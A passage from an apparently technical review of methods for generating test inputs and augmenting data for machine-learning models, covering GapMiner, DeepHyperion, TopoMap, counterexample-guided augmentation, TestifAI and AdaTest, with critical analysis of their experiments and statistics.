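The force changes from repulsion to attraction at $2^{1/6}\sigma$, or about $1.12\sigma$, where the potential is lowest. The paper describes $\sigma$ as the distance where this change happens, but the table shows that the force is still strongly repulsive there.

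The paper also has a sign error. It prints the expression for $F(r)$ above as $dV/dr$, although differentiating $V$ gives the negative of that expression. This matters because the agent follows the sum of the forces from its neighbours,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \vec{u}_i\, F(r_i)$$

and the paper defines $\vec{u}_i$ as pointing from the agent towards neighbour $i$. With the printed expression, a neighbour at distance $\sigma$ would pull the agent in and one at $1.5\sigma$ would push it away, the opposite of what the text describes. The true derivative, −24 at $\sigma$, gives the right behaviour. The published plots show agents settling in gaps, so the program probably has the correct sign, but anyone rebuilding the search from the paper would need to fix the formula.

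Where an agent settles depends on $\sigma$. Suppose it is on a line, midway between two data points. If each point is $\sigma$ away, both push equally, and if the agent drifts towards one, the nearer point pushes it back to the middle. If each is $1.5\sigma$ away, both pull equally, but if the agent drifts towards one, the nearer point pulls harder, and the agent comes to rest a little over $1.12\sigma$ from it, off-centre in the gap. In the storage experiments, the researchers set $\sigma$ to the mean distance of the nine nearest neighbours, which should usually keep agents near the middle.

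Each agent took up to 400 small steps and recorded its position every ten steps. Agents don't interact, so many can run at once, and the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of variables. The search can also go beyond the existing data. When Zhang and colleagues ran it six times on the wine table, starting from isolated points and adding the results after each run, the new points moved further and further from the original wines.

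Some of these points may be impossible. The search treats the variables as independent, so it could propose a wine that is high in alcohol but as dense as syrup. Users can write constraints that stop an agent when it enters a forbidden area, much like the validation rules for grids, but they have to know which constraints to write. The researchers also acknowledge that random starting positions are likely to miss important regions.

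### Editing candidates and handing over to a network

The main demonstration concerns a storage system with two layers of fast cache in front of a slower device. The goal is high throughput (the amount of data handled per second) at a low purchase price. The researchers measured throughput by replaying a week of recorded disk activity in a simulator.

GapMiner shows each candidate configuration as a line crossing a row of vertical axes, one for each variable. An expert can drag the line to a new value on any axis. Shading beside each axis shows which values are common in the data and which tend to go with good results. Another plot puts the candidate in the centre and its nearest neighbours around it at their true distances, which helps the expert see whether data surrounds the gap or lies on one side of it.

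The program also draws a map using principal component analysis, a projection that keeps the directions in which the data varies most. Unlike UMAP and t-SNE, it has a fixed rule for placing new points, so changing one variable always moves a dot in the same direction. The map can still mislead, as it did in the example session when an invited expert took a cheap configuration that performed poorly and moved it near the good ones. This didn't work, because the size and write delay of the first cache hardly affect a dot's position but apparently matter a lot for performance. He then used the shading to move both variables to common values, and performance in the simulator improved a lot.

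At that stage, the expert had looked at the search's proposals and decided not to verify any of them. The improvement the paper describes in most detail therefore came from moving a known configuration towards well-populated values, not from filling an empty region.

GapMiner also trains a neural network to predict how configurations will perform, and retrains it as the simulator verifies new ones. The user sets two limits for the network's average error, which in this session were 20 and 10 per cent. Above 20 per cent, the expert decides which candidates are worth verifying. Below 20 per cent, the network helps to screen them. Below 10 per cent, the program can run without the expert, and it also adjusts candidates by gradient ascent, which changes the variables in the direction that most increases predicted performance.

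A low average error is a risky basis for handing over a search of empty regions, because the network can predict familiar configurations well and unfamiliar ones poorly. Before the network reached either limit, the expert found that it had badly underestimated his improved configuration because it had too little data of that kind. Underestimates may cause the program to miss good candidates, and gradient ascent tends to lead to configurations the network overestimates. Continuing to check some candidates in the simulator would reveal both problems.

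### The user study measured storage performance

Zhang and colleagues asked 10 graduate students with computer science backgrounds to improve on a set of 200 storage configurations. The students could search as often as they liked, with 50 candidates per search, but could verify only five configurations in the simulator. Their reward was the area of the price–throughput plot dominated by the Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on both price and throughput. The reward grew when a student found a configuration that was cheaper, faster or both.

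The researchers compared the students with two automatic methods, the empty-space search on its own and random sampling. Each method produced 150 candidates per run, because the students had searched three times on average. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues enlarged the study to 17 students and got nearly the same results.

| Method | Mean reward, 10 students | Mean reward, 17 students |
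|---|---|---|
| Student using GapMiner | 0.393 | 0.388 |
| Empty-space search alone | 0.319 | 0.320 |
| Random sampling | 0.295 | 0.298 |

The students did significantly better than either automatic method, although their individual rewards in the smaller study ranged from 0.287 to 0.518. The search alone did not differ significantly from random sampling (p = 0.580 with 10 runs each). The advantage therefore came from having a person use the whole program. The study can't show how much the empty-space search contributed, because students could also start from random candidates or the best known configurations, and no group used the same interface without the search.

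The search did better in later experiments without users. Starting with 1,000 known configurations, it achieved a mean reward of 0.450, compared with 0.409 for random sampling and 0.413 for a random walk with the same number of steps. These differences were statistically significant over 50 repetitions. However, the same neural network, which had an average error of 7.9 per cent, both selected the best candidates and supplied the performance figures used to score them. Finding more configurations that the network overrated would also have raised the search's reward.

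These experiments were about optimization and did not measure safety or robustness. In optimization, an empty region is valuable if it contains a better design. A tester looks for regions where a model fails, which may be different ones. The storage task also had a simulator that can calculate the throughput of any configuration. Most safety tests have no equivalent, because no simulator can determine whether a model's answer to a new kind of prompt is acceptable.

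### Misread digits

The experiment closest to a robustness test used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that recognized the digits with 99.17 per cent accuracy. They also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image of 28 by 28 pixels into four numbers and can turn four numbers back into an image. They ran the search from random starting points in the latent space defined by these four numbers, then decoded the points it found into images, as Vec2Text does for sentences in Amplio.

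The paper reports that the classifier misread "numerous meaningful empty-space images" and describes two in an appendix. A person made one by starting with a 7 and dragging its line on the axes to move it slightly in the latent space. A faint stroke appeared at the top, which in the researchers' view turned the digit into a 9, but the classifier still read it as a 7. The search found the other, a 7 that the classifier read as a 5.

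These examples show that even a classifier that rarely misreads ordinary test images can misread images from sparsely covered parts of a latent space. The paper and its appendices give neither the number of images generated nor the number misread, so the error rate there is unknown. At 99.17 per cent accuracy, a classifier would misread about 83 of every 10,000 ordinary images, so a handful of errors among thousands of new images would be unremarkable.

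A failure rate would also need a comparison, because the decoder may produce blurry or distorted images even in well-populated areas of the latent space, and these could confuse the classifier. Decoding an equal number of points from those areas, and another set chosen at random, would show whether the gaps cause more errors. People who hadn't seen the classifier's answers would have to label all the images, because a 7 that is turning into a 9 may have no correct label they can agree on.

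The researchers did not retrain the classifier on the misread images, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether doing so would make it more reliable. The journal version leaves the digit experiment out of its main text.

### Wine labels copied from neighbours

The wine experiment did involve training on new examples. The table lists 11 chemical properties of each wine and a quality score from 3 to 8. Almost 85 per cent of the wines score 5 or 6, and only 1 per cent score 3 or 8. To add wines with uncommon scores, Zhang and colleagues identified the chemical values typical of each score and searched only within those ranges. They added more than 6,000 points, and the accuracy of a network that predicts quality rose from 60 to 80 per cent.

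Nobody had made or tasted the new wines, so the researchers gave each one the score of its nearest existing neighbour. They call this a widely used strategy and cite SMOTE, but SMOTE places a new point between two examples of the same rare class and gives it the label they share. A GapMiner point gets its label from only one neighbour, and the search is designed to keep the point away from that neighbour. Copied labels are therefore least reliable where new examples would be most informative. A point in the middle of a gap between a wine that scores 4 and one that scores 7 gets the score of whichever wine is slightly closer, although the real wine might score 5 or be undrinkable. Restricting the search to typical ranges probably prevents some of these errors, but the researchers couldn't verify any of the labels.

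The reported accuracy is also hard to interpret, because neither the paper nor its appendices explain how the researchers separated test data from training data. If the test set included generated wines, the network got credit for reproducing copied labels. Suppose a table has 1,500 real wines and 6,000 generated ones, and the test set is a random sample of both. A network that scores 60 per cent on real wines and 85 per cent on generated ones will have an overall accuracy of 80 per cent, even if it hasn't improved on real wine at all. (These numbers are invented.)

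The size of the improvement suggests that something like this happened. Wines that score neither 5 nor 6 make up just over 15 per cent of the original table. Even if the network had misjudged all of them before and none afterwards, its accuracy on the original mix would have risen by only about 15 percentage points. A rise of 20 points requires either better predictions for wines that score 5 or 6, which were not the target, or a different mix of wines in the test set.

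Testing only on real wines would not be enough if the researchers had generated the new points before setting those wines aside. A generated point in the training set could then have a label copied from a test wine, so the network would be trained on information from the test set.

The paper also reports that the network's mean squared error in predicting free sulphur dioxide, a preservative, fell from 0.018 to 0.002. The search set the new wines' sulphur dioxide values along with their other properties, so these values are no better verified than the quality scores.

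A sound version of the experiment would set aside some real wines before running the search on the rest, then report accuracy on the reserved wines separately for each quality score, because overall accuracy reflects little of how the network does on rare scores. Training other networks on 6,000 points from SMOTE, and on 6,000 random points with copied labels, would show whether targeting empty space helps. Even then, the test set would contain so few wines with scores of 3 and 8 that a few of them could change the result.

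## Expert-defined maps of test inputs for digit recognition and driving

In the GapMiner experiment, nobody could say what kind of digit was missing because the four numbers describing each digit had no names. A feature map avoids this problem because it is a grid whose axes are named, measurable properties of an input, such as a digit's slant and stroke thickness, with one cell for each combination of values. In *DEEPHYPERION*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) built a program that generates inputs for as many cells as it can and looks in each cell for one that makes a model fail. They tested it on a digit classifier and on the steering network of a simulated car.

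### Choosing and measuring the axes

The researchers choose axes by open coding, in which people label examples without a fixed list of labels. For digits, three of them examined 30 MNIST images, two people per image, and used a five-point scale to rate whatever properties seemed relevant. They came up with boldness, smoothness and discontinuity (how far the stroke breaks into separate pieces), and added rotation at a meeting held to settle disagreements. They then rated 600 more images, one person per image.

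The search program needs properties it can compute, so the researchers wrote several formulas for each property and looked for the one that correlated best with the human ratings.

| Property | Computed measure | Agreement between raters | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Number of bright pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections | 100% | 0.90 |
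| Rotation | Slope of a line fitted to the digit's pixels | Not measured | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |

Two ratings counted as agreeing if they differed by at most one point. People who rated at random would agree 52 per cent of the time, so the figure for smoothness is poor, and the researchers dropped that property. They kept rotation, although its correlation was only 0.43. The formula therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings, and some digits in a "strongly tilted" cell won't look strongly tilted to a person.

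For driving, the four researchers rated 440 roads and chose the sharpest bend, the number of turns and the range of compass directions, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.66. They also took two measures of the car's behaviour from earlier work: how much its steering angle varies and its mean distance from the lane centre. The program can compute these two measures only after a simulated drive.

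### One iteration of the search

DeepHyperion uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune that keeps the best candidate found so far in every cell. In DeepHyperion, the best candidate is the one with the lowest score, and lower scores mean worse behaviour by the model. For a digit, the score is the classifier's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other, so a negative score means the classifier misread the digit. For a road, the score is the lowest value of $w/2 - d$ during the drive, where $w$ is the lane's width and $d$ is the car's distance from the lane centre. This score is negative if the car's centre leaves the lane.

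The program traces each MNIST image as a set of Bézier curves, then moves the few control points that determine their shape instead of changing pixels directly. Similarly, it describes a road by points along its centre line and joins them with a smooth curve.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the axes are boldness and discontinuity and the program is working on 5s. It picks a filled cell at random and copies the image there. The classifier assigns that image 62 per cent confidence of being a 5 and 35 per cent of being a 6, for a score of 0.27. The program moves the copy's control points slightly, then checks that they are still inside the 28 by 28 grid and that the new image differs from the old one. If either check fails, it tries another change.

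The new image has 92 bright pixels and a total distance between sections of 8.6. To find its cell, the program multiplies each property $f_i$ by a constant $\alpha_i$ and rounds down:

$$x_i = \lfloor \alpha_i f_i \rfloor$$

With constants of 0.1 and 0.5, the image belongs in cell (9, 4). The classifier now assigns 41 per cent to 5 and 55 per cent to 6, so the score is −0.14. If cell (9, 4) is empty or holds an image with a higher score, the program stores the new image there. Otherwise, it discards the new image. The original 5 stays in its own cell either way, and the next iteration begins.

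(Zohdinasab and colleagues write that a new input enters a cell if its fitness is "higher", but they define both scores so that lower values mean worse behaviour. Anyone rebuilding the program should check the direction.)

The program picks its starting cell at random, so it doesn't spend all its time on the most promising failures, as an ordinary evolutionary search might. In the digit experiment, it started with 900 images of 5s, kept the 800 most spread out across the map, and ran for an hour. In the road experiment, it had ten hours because each drive takes several minutes to simulate.

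### Failures on digits and roads

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with two other generators. DeepJanus, by two of the same researchers, alters the same curves but searches for pairs of similar inputs where the model handles only one correctly. DLFuzz alters pixels to activate more of the network's neurons, an approach still in use, as in *FuzzInsight* (2026). DLFuzz can't change the shape of a road, so Zohdinasab's team used it only on digits. Each generator had the same amount of time, with 30 runs on digits and 10 in the BeamNG driving simulator. The digit classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images was 99.8 per cent.

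| Program | Digit failures per run | Road failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, depending on the axes | 1,163 to 7,292 | 140 to 213 |
| DeepJanus | 43 | 5 |
| DLFuzz | 111 | Not used |

The number of cells with failures is more informative than these totals. The maps had at most 625 cells (25 levels per axis), so 7,292 failures average at least 11 per cell. Many are probably near-copies, because each new input is a small alteration of an earlier one. DeepHyperion still did best when counted by cells. On digits, it found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of axes, and with slant and boldness as the axes, it led the next best program by more than 250 cells. On roads, its best pair was steering variation and distance from the lane centre. It filled 112 cells of that map and found failures in 53, while DeepJanus found failures in about five.

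The comparison favours DeepHyperion because it measures success along the axes that DeepHyperion searched. The other two programs were not designed to vary slant and boldness. Still, a tester would learn more from DeepHyperion about where a classifier is weak, since it filled up to eight times as many cells on digits.

The researchers also calculated the share of generated inputs that failed in each cell. They marked a cell as high-risk if this share was above 80 per cent and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65 per cent. Thin 5s that lean to the left stood out as high-risk. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even a cell where every input fails needs at least eight inputs to qualify. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat inputs as independent when many in the same cell are descended from one another.

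For roads, the maps with clear high-risk regions each had at least one axis for the car's behaviour. The map of turns against sharpest bend, which are both features of the road, had no clear high-risk regions. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural properties may be better at characterising failures, but this is partly circular, because a car that drives near the edge of its lane is more likely to cross it. Behavioural axes are also harder to use for data augmentation. A person can draw a sharp bend directly, but has to know what makes the car drive near the edge before drawing a road that causes it.

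The researchers did not retrain either network on the failures, so these results concern testing only.

### Learned regions in place of expert axes

Five years after DeepHyperion, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) wrote in *TOPOMAP* that they knew of no other approach that explores the space of input features while generating tests. They wanted to avoid the expert work that DeepHyperion requires. Their program, TopoMap, computes an embedding of each existing input and groups the embeddings into clusters, which become the regions of the map.

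The choice of embedding and clustering algorithm can change the map completely, so TopoMap tries several combinations. For each one, it trains a network to predict an input's cluster from the original input, and it measures how well the network separates every pair of clusters $A$ and $B$. The published formula simplifies to

$$w_{A,B} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{AA}}{|A|} + \frac{n_{BB}}{|B|}\right)$$

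Here $n_{AA}$ is the number of inputs from $A$ that the network places correctly, and $|A|$ is the number from $A$ that it places in either $A$ or $B$. The terms for $B$ are defined the same way. Guessing between the two clusters gives 0.5. TopoMap keeps the combination whose worst pair has the highest value. On MNIST this produced 90 clusters, and the worst pair scored 0.94, but on speech recordings the worst pair in the best map scored 0.44, below guessing.

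De Vita and colleagues asked people recruited online to do the same task. Each participant saw 15 examples from each of two clusters and then sorted 20 new images between them. People's accuracy correlated with the network's at 0.74 across 30 pairs of digit clusters. With CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was 0.35 and not statistically significant, so the network may separate photographs by features that people can't see. For digits, 65 per cent of participants said they used boldness and 58 per cent orientation, two of the properties that DeepHyperion's experts had chosen.

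To find out whether the clusters help with testing, the researchers damaged networks, for example by training them on wrong labels or at a bad learning rate. They then looked for a few clusters whose images showed that a damaged network performed worse than a sound one. On average, 9 per cent of the test data was enough. Random selections of the same size revealed the damage 35 percentage points less often.

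This comparison is biased towards TopoMap. The researchers ranked the clusters after seeing which images the damaged network got wrong, then added clusters until they detected the damage, so the method had to succeed. The random selections used no such information. A fairer test would choose clusters using one kind of damage and try them on another. Clusters chosen this way might still detect the damage, since on MNIST the most useful cluster appeared in 68 per cent of the selections across different kinds of damage.

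De Vita and colleagues could compare the two maps only on MNIST. They sorted the same test images into DeepHyperion's cells and TopoMap's clusters, with about 40 regions per digit in each. In TopoMap's selections, 96 per cent of the images helped to reveal damage that the full test set could detect, compared with 88 per cent in DeepHyperion's. For subtler damage, the figures were 89 and 77 per cent. But by the paper's definition, the selections averaged only about three images for TopoMap and four or five for DeepHyperion in the first case, and five or six for both in the second. So these differences amount to about one image per selection or less. Each map was better at keeping misread images together on three of six networks.

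TopoMap's clearest advantage is that it needs no hand-made axes or input generator, so it also works on speech and news articles. However, its regions have no names, and because every cluster contains some inputs, the map can show that a kind of input is rare but not that it is missing. If a tester later adds a new kind of input, a clustering method such as K-means will put it in the nearest existing cluster. On DeepHyperion's grid, the same input could fall in a blank cell, where the tester would see that it was new.

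### Retraining a car detector on its errors

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tested whether training on failures makes a model more reliable. They generated road scenes that a car detector got wrong, added them to its training set, and retrained the detector.

The image generator places one to three cars on a road, using a library of 35 road scenes and 36 car models. Fourteen variables control the background, the cars and their positions, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the picture. A person decides which placements make sense for each road by drawing a trapezoid where cars may appear and setting how large a car should look at the trapezoid's near and far edges. The correct answer for each image follows from where the generator placed the cars.

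A sampler picks values for the variables, and the detector then draws boxes around the cars it finds. An image counts as an error if precision (the share of boxes that match a car) or recall (the share of cars found) is below 0.75. The program records each error in a table with its settings and a description, such as the colour of the car or the type of road.

In a table of 500 errors, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind while the other cars faced the camera. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. But the table lists only errors, so it doesn't show how often the sampler produced that scene. Thirteen errors would support the conclusion if the sampler had produced 15 such images, but not if it had produced 1,000. The analysis of brightness and position is also unclear. The researchers say that a large coefficient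 means a setting hardly matters, then treat large coefficients as evidence that the detector is sensitive to those settings.

Even so, the researchers found more errors when they limited the sampler to settings that were common in the table. They found 329 in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 using random sampling and 287 using a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than chance.

For the main experiment, they trained a detector on 1,500 generated images. Its precision and recall on ordinary test images were both about 98 per cent. They then collected 1,500 errors with each of four samplers, using half for training and half for testing. For comparison, they trained another detector with ordinary augmentation, altering 750 of the original images by cropping, flipping and blurring. The table shows averages over five test sets of errors, one from each sampler and one mixed.

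| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 60.0 | 71.7 |
| With ordinary augmentation | 64.9 | 76.2 |
| With errors from random sampling | 74.5 | 86.3 |
| With errors from a Halton sequence | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| With errors from cross-entropy sampling | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| With errors that differ by a minimum distance | 75.0 | 86.0 |

Ordinary augmentation improved precision and recall by four to five percentage points. Adding errors improved precision by 14 to 16 points and recall by 6 to 15. Dreossi and colleagues credit the Halton sequence with the best overall result because its errors are more diverse, but its lead over random sampling is negligible. (Their text gives its recall gain as 14.57 points, but the entries in their results table average 13.3.)

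The test images were all ones the original detector had got wrong. A detector trained on the same data from a different random start would probably do slightly better on them, so some of the improvement over the first row may be luck. The difference from ordinary augmentation is more reliable, because both retrained detectors benefited from this effect.

The experiment lacks an untargeted control of 750 new scenes added without checking whether the detector failed on them. The added failure scenes contain new combinations of cars and roads, which cropping and blurring do not create, so new scenes alone might explain part of the gain. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because random sampling produced an error about once in 100 attempts, and 750 unselected scenes would therefore include only about eight errors.

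Adding just 250 images chosen with the help of the error table gave a precision of 76.6 per cent and a recall of 88.1 per cent on the mixed test set, almost the same as adding 750 errors from random sampling. This suggests that knowing what the errors have in common can greatly reduce the amount of training data needed.

In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues repeated the whole cycle. Generating enough errors took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they gave up on the fourth after more than 50. Performance on ordinary test images stayed at about 98 per cent or higher. They treat the growing difficulty of finding errors as informal assurance, but that assurance covers only scenes their generator can make from its 35 roads and 36 car models. They did not test any of the detectors on real photographs.

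### Predicting the effect of several changes at once

A camera image can be dark, blurred and zoomed in at once, and a model that handles each change alone may fail when they occur together. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) let experts choose which changes to test and divide each into severity levels from 0 (no change) to 5. For a combination of levels $\sigma$, robustness $r_\sigma$ is the share of test inputs the model still gets right.

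Three changes with six levels each, including no change, give a grid of 216 cells. One cell has no change, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI tests the first 91 and predicts the other 125. Changes often interact, so Arif and colleagues train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the results of the 91 tests. If the changes acted independently, multiplication would be enough. A model that gets 90, 80 and 70 per cent of inputs right under three separate changes would get $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$, or about 50 per cent, right under all three.

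They evaluated this on four image tasks, including digits and driving scenes, and on a language task. Skipping the 125 tests saved 58 per cent of the model runs. On the image tasks, stopping each test once its result had settled raised this saving to between 62 and 83 per cent.

The main result Arif and colleagues report is an error below 7 per cent for groups of combinations. However, the largest error was 10.9 percentage points for the group in which all three changes have a severity of at least 3. They also report that more than 90 per cent of the errors for single combinations were within 10 points, but this figure includes the 91 combinations that the forest was trained on. If all the larger errors were among the 125 predicted combinations, up to 17 per cent of those predictions could be off by more than 10 points.

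The forest also can't predict an accuracy lower than the worst result in its training data, because its predictions are averages of those results. The training data include at most two changes at a time. If the example above used only one severity level per change, the worst result with two changes would be 56 per cent ($0.8 \times 0.7$), and the forest could not predict the 50 per cent expected for all three. It will tend to overestimate a model's robustness to the most damaging combinations, which is more dangerous in a safety test than underestimating it. Running some of the three-change tests reduces the problem, and Arif and colleagues recommend this when testers suspect strong interactions. They show that their choice of tests works better than a random one, but they don't compare the forest with simple multiplication.

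### When a change alters the correct answer

Counting failures makes sense only if the generated inputs are valid. Zohdinasab and colleagues note that some of their bold 5s are hard to recognise because part of the stroke forms a circle, so they can look like a 6 or a 9. A classifier that labels such an image a 6 may be right. GapMiner's altered 7 raised the same problem.

DeepHyperion's search makes this more likely. Moving a few control points slightly keeps a digit realistic, but the program repeatedly makes small changes to its own results for an hour, and no rule limits how far a digit can drift from the original. When a 5 has turned into an obvious 6, the classifier confidently classifies it as a 6, but the program still labels it a 5. The image therefore gets an excellent score and can replace a real failure in its cell. The researchers did not have people check the generated digits,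 so nobody knows how many of the 7,292 failures are real.

Roads are less affected, because the car should stay in its lane whatever the road looks like. The program also rejects roads that cross themselves. But it has no rule against bends too sharp for any driver, so it would count leaving the lane on such a bend as a failure of the network.

Two of DeepHyperion's researchers, Riccio and Tonella, later studied invalid inputs empirically in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). A feature map makes human checking easier because a reviewer can look at one image per cell, at most 625 in total, instead of thousands. Reviewers should not see the intended label or the classifier's answer, since either could influence how they read an ambiguous digit. By the time they find an invalid image, however, the program may already have discarded a valid failure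 from the same cell. Keeping several images per cell or checking them during the search would help.

TopoMap avoids the problem of finding correct labels by sorting existing images that already have them, but it doesn't produce new images. Dreossi and colleagues get the correct labels from the image generator, which also checks that each car is visible.

TestifAI lets experts choose which changes are realistic and offers a quality score as a further check. For images, this is the Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of altered images differs from the originals. For text, it is BERTScore, which compares meaning. Testers can exclude combinations that score too poorly, and TestifAI can predict these scores from tests with one or two changes, as it does for accuracy.

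The scores are only a rough guide. For driving scenes, Arif and colleagues judged by eye that distances up to about 0.06 were generally acceptable. But in their CIFAR-10 examples, some images with the same distance were recognisable and others were not, and some with a larger distance were easier to recognise than others with a smaller one.

A good score also doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. In TestifAI's language task, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" in one of them is harmless, but replacing it with "shoddy" could give the questions different meanings while leaving most of the sentence intact. Testers still have to read a sample of the altered inputs to choose a threshold and find labels that are no longer correct.

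## AdaTest and AdaVision, in which people steer a generator towards failures

AdaTest needs a person throughout the search, whereas DeepHyperion's experts choose the axes of the map beforehand and then leave the program to run. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, which was built at Microsoft Research to test language software such as sentiment classifiers and translators. A language model writes candidate tests, AdaTest runs them on the model under test (the target), and a person keeps the good ones. These become the examples for the next batch, so the search moves towards inputs that the target gets wrong.

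This cycle is called the Testing Loop. In the slower Debugging Loop, the user trains the target on its failures, then tests it again to see whether the training has caused new ones.

### One topic through several rounds

A test in AdaTest is an input with an expectation about the output. For example, a sentiment classifier should not rate "This is not good" as positive. The user sorts tests into topics, which form a tree like folders on a computer. One participant in the study described below tested Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier on negated praise and kept these four suggestions, in this order.

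| Test | What is new in it | Target's confidence that it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | Plain negation | 0 |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | Negated opinion about a named food | 0.28 |
| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | Less common dish, without "any" | 0.60 |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | Stronger praise under the negation | 0.94 |

In each round, AdaTest puts about seven tests from the topic into a prompt, with those closest to failing last because the end of the prompt influences the output most. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 then generates between 25 and 150 continuations. AdaTest runs them all on the target and sorts them by a failure score, which in this topic is the confidence in the right-hand column. The user reads only the top few. The target passes the first test in the table easily, but each test the user keeps leads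 to suggestions closer to failing, and the target clearly gets the last one wrong.

The user has to check the suggestions because the sorting also favours invalid tests. If GPT-3 drifts off topic and writes real praise, the target correctly rates it as positive, but the sentence goes to the top of the list as an apparent failure.

If AdaTest always used the highest-scoring tests, the prompt would soon fill with variations on one sentence. To prevent this, it adds random noise to the scores, skips tests with 25 per cent probability, and penalizes tests whose embeddings are close to that of a test already in the prompt.

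Users can also ask GPT-3 to suggest names for new topics. If a topic has no tests yet, AdaTest uses examples from neighbouring topics, so users can start in an empty region by naming it. Amplio doesn't allow this.

### Five and ten times as many failures per minute

Ribeiro and Lundberg first compared AdaTest with CheckList, a tool in which people write test templates with blanks to fill. Ten people with a background in machine learning each did eight tasks of eight minutes, half with each tool. The tasks covered the sentiment classifier and GPT-2 used for autocomplete, and each began with four tests that the target passed. The researchers gave both tools similar interfaces, varied the order, and removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting.

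Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Only one participant found fewer with it on any task, and by a single test. (The paper counts this as one case in 80, but ten people with four pairs of tasks each make 40 comparisons.)

The tenfold figure comes from a study in which 24 people without technical training looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective API, a content moderation tool, would rate as toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes in a version of Dynabench, a platform on which people write difficult examples by hand, and then ten minutes with AdaTest. Because AdaTest always came second, practice probably helped. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate from people's improvement by hand on their second topic that practice could account for at most a 2.5-fold gain, which would still leave AdaTest four times as productive.

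Half the participants were progressive and half conservative, and each also wrote statements on behalf of the other side. Six more people then judged whether they might post the statements written for their own side. They approved statements by real members of their side twice as often as those by participants from the other side. A tester who doesn't belong to a group may therefore be a poor judge of which tests are valid for it.

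Both studies counted failures but not how many different kinds there were. Wrong ratings for a sentence about eggs and a similar one about pizza may have the same cause. A smaller comparison gives some figures on variety. In it, a bilingual speaker spent a total of 20 minutes looking for gender errors in English–Portuguese translation, partly by hand and partly with AdaTest. By hand, the speaker tried 15 subjects and 11 predicates and found 4 errors. With AdaTest, the speaker found 32 errors, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates. Variety roughly doubled while errors rose eightfold, though only one person took part.

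All these targets date from 2022 or earlier. Current language models would probably fail much less often on such simple sentences, and a current generator would probably write fewer invalid tests than GPT-3 did, so the ratios could now be quite different.

### Helping people test their hunches

AdaTest's users could ask for tests similar to those they had saved, but they couldn't tell the generator what they suspected. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) addressed this with AdaTest++, a new version described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. They first watched six researchers audit a sentiment classifier. All six had more than seven years' experience studying the social effects of algorithms.

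The researchers' two main strategies were to start with known weaknesses of language models, such as sarcasm and negation, and then to form hypotheses from the failures they found. One researcher saw the classifier rate "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive and suspected that it would misjudge any sentence in which bad news follows good.

AdaTest++ lets users test such a hypothesis by writing an instruction to the generator or editing one of five templates. One template fixes part of a sentence and has the language model write the rest. For example, the model might complete "The employee gives their best effort but" with a mildly negative remark. The program also keeps the topic tree visible, with counts of passed and failed tests, and adds a "Not sure" label.

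Six practitioners at a technology company then audited a model for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier. The others tested a question-answering program based on GPT-3, which also wrote the suggestions. Each person saved an average of 27.6 failures for Azure or 19.6 for GPT-3, and together the six covered 26 topics.

Azure rated "He was born into a poor family" as negative and the same sentence about a wealthy family as positive. It also rated several neutral sentences about female priests as negative. GPT-3 failed at simple arithmetic, invented restaurants in Seattle, and stated there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round. Some answers were hard to judge. One auditor told GPT-3 that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. GPT-3 answered 32, which is correct arithmetic but ignores the pattern in the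 question, and the auditor chose "Not sure".

The rate of about 0.8 failures per minute is within the range of 0.6 to 2 from earlier studies of AdaTest, although those studies gave users a narrow topic and tests to start from. Rastogi and colleagues didn't have anyone do the same audits with the original AdaTest, so the study can't show whether the changes helped people find more failures.

People who follow their hunches may collect only evidence that supports them. Two auditors who suspected that GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic didn't save the questions it answered correctly. Another asked for sentences that show bias against Mormons but not for neutral sentences about Mormons to compare them with. A folder of ten failures looks the same whether the model failed 10 times out of 12 or 10 times out of 200. Saving every test automatically, including those the user ignores, would help distinguish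 a systematic weakness from a few odd errors.

### AdaVision searches among photographs

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues applied the same idea to images in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022; presented at ICCV 2023). Their program, AdaVision, retrieves photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images. It uses CLIP, a network that embeds texts and images in the same space, so that a photograph of a stop sign lies close to the words "stop sign".

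The user types a topic and labels some of the photographs that AdaVision returns as passed, failed or off-topic. The program mixes the embeddings of up to three on-topic images, preferably failures, into one embedding $q_i$. It then interpolates between this and the topic's embedding $q_t$:

$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\,q_i + \frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\,q_t$$

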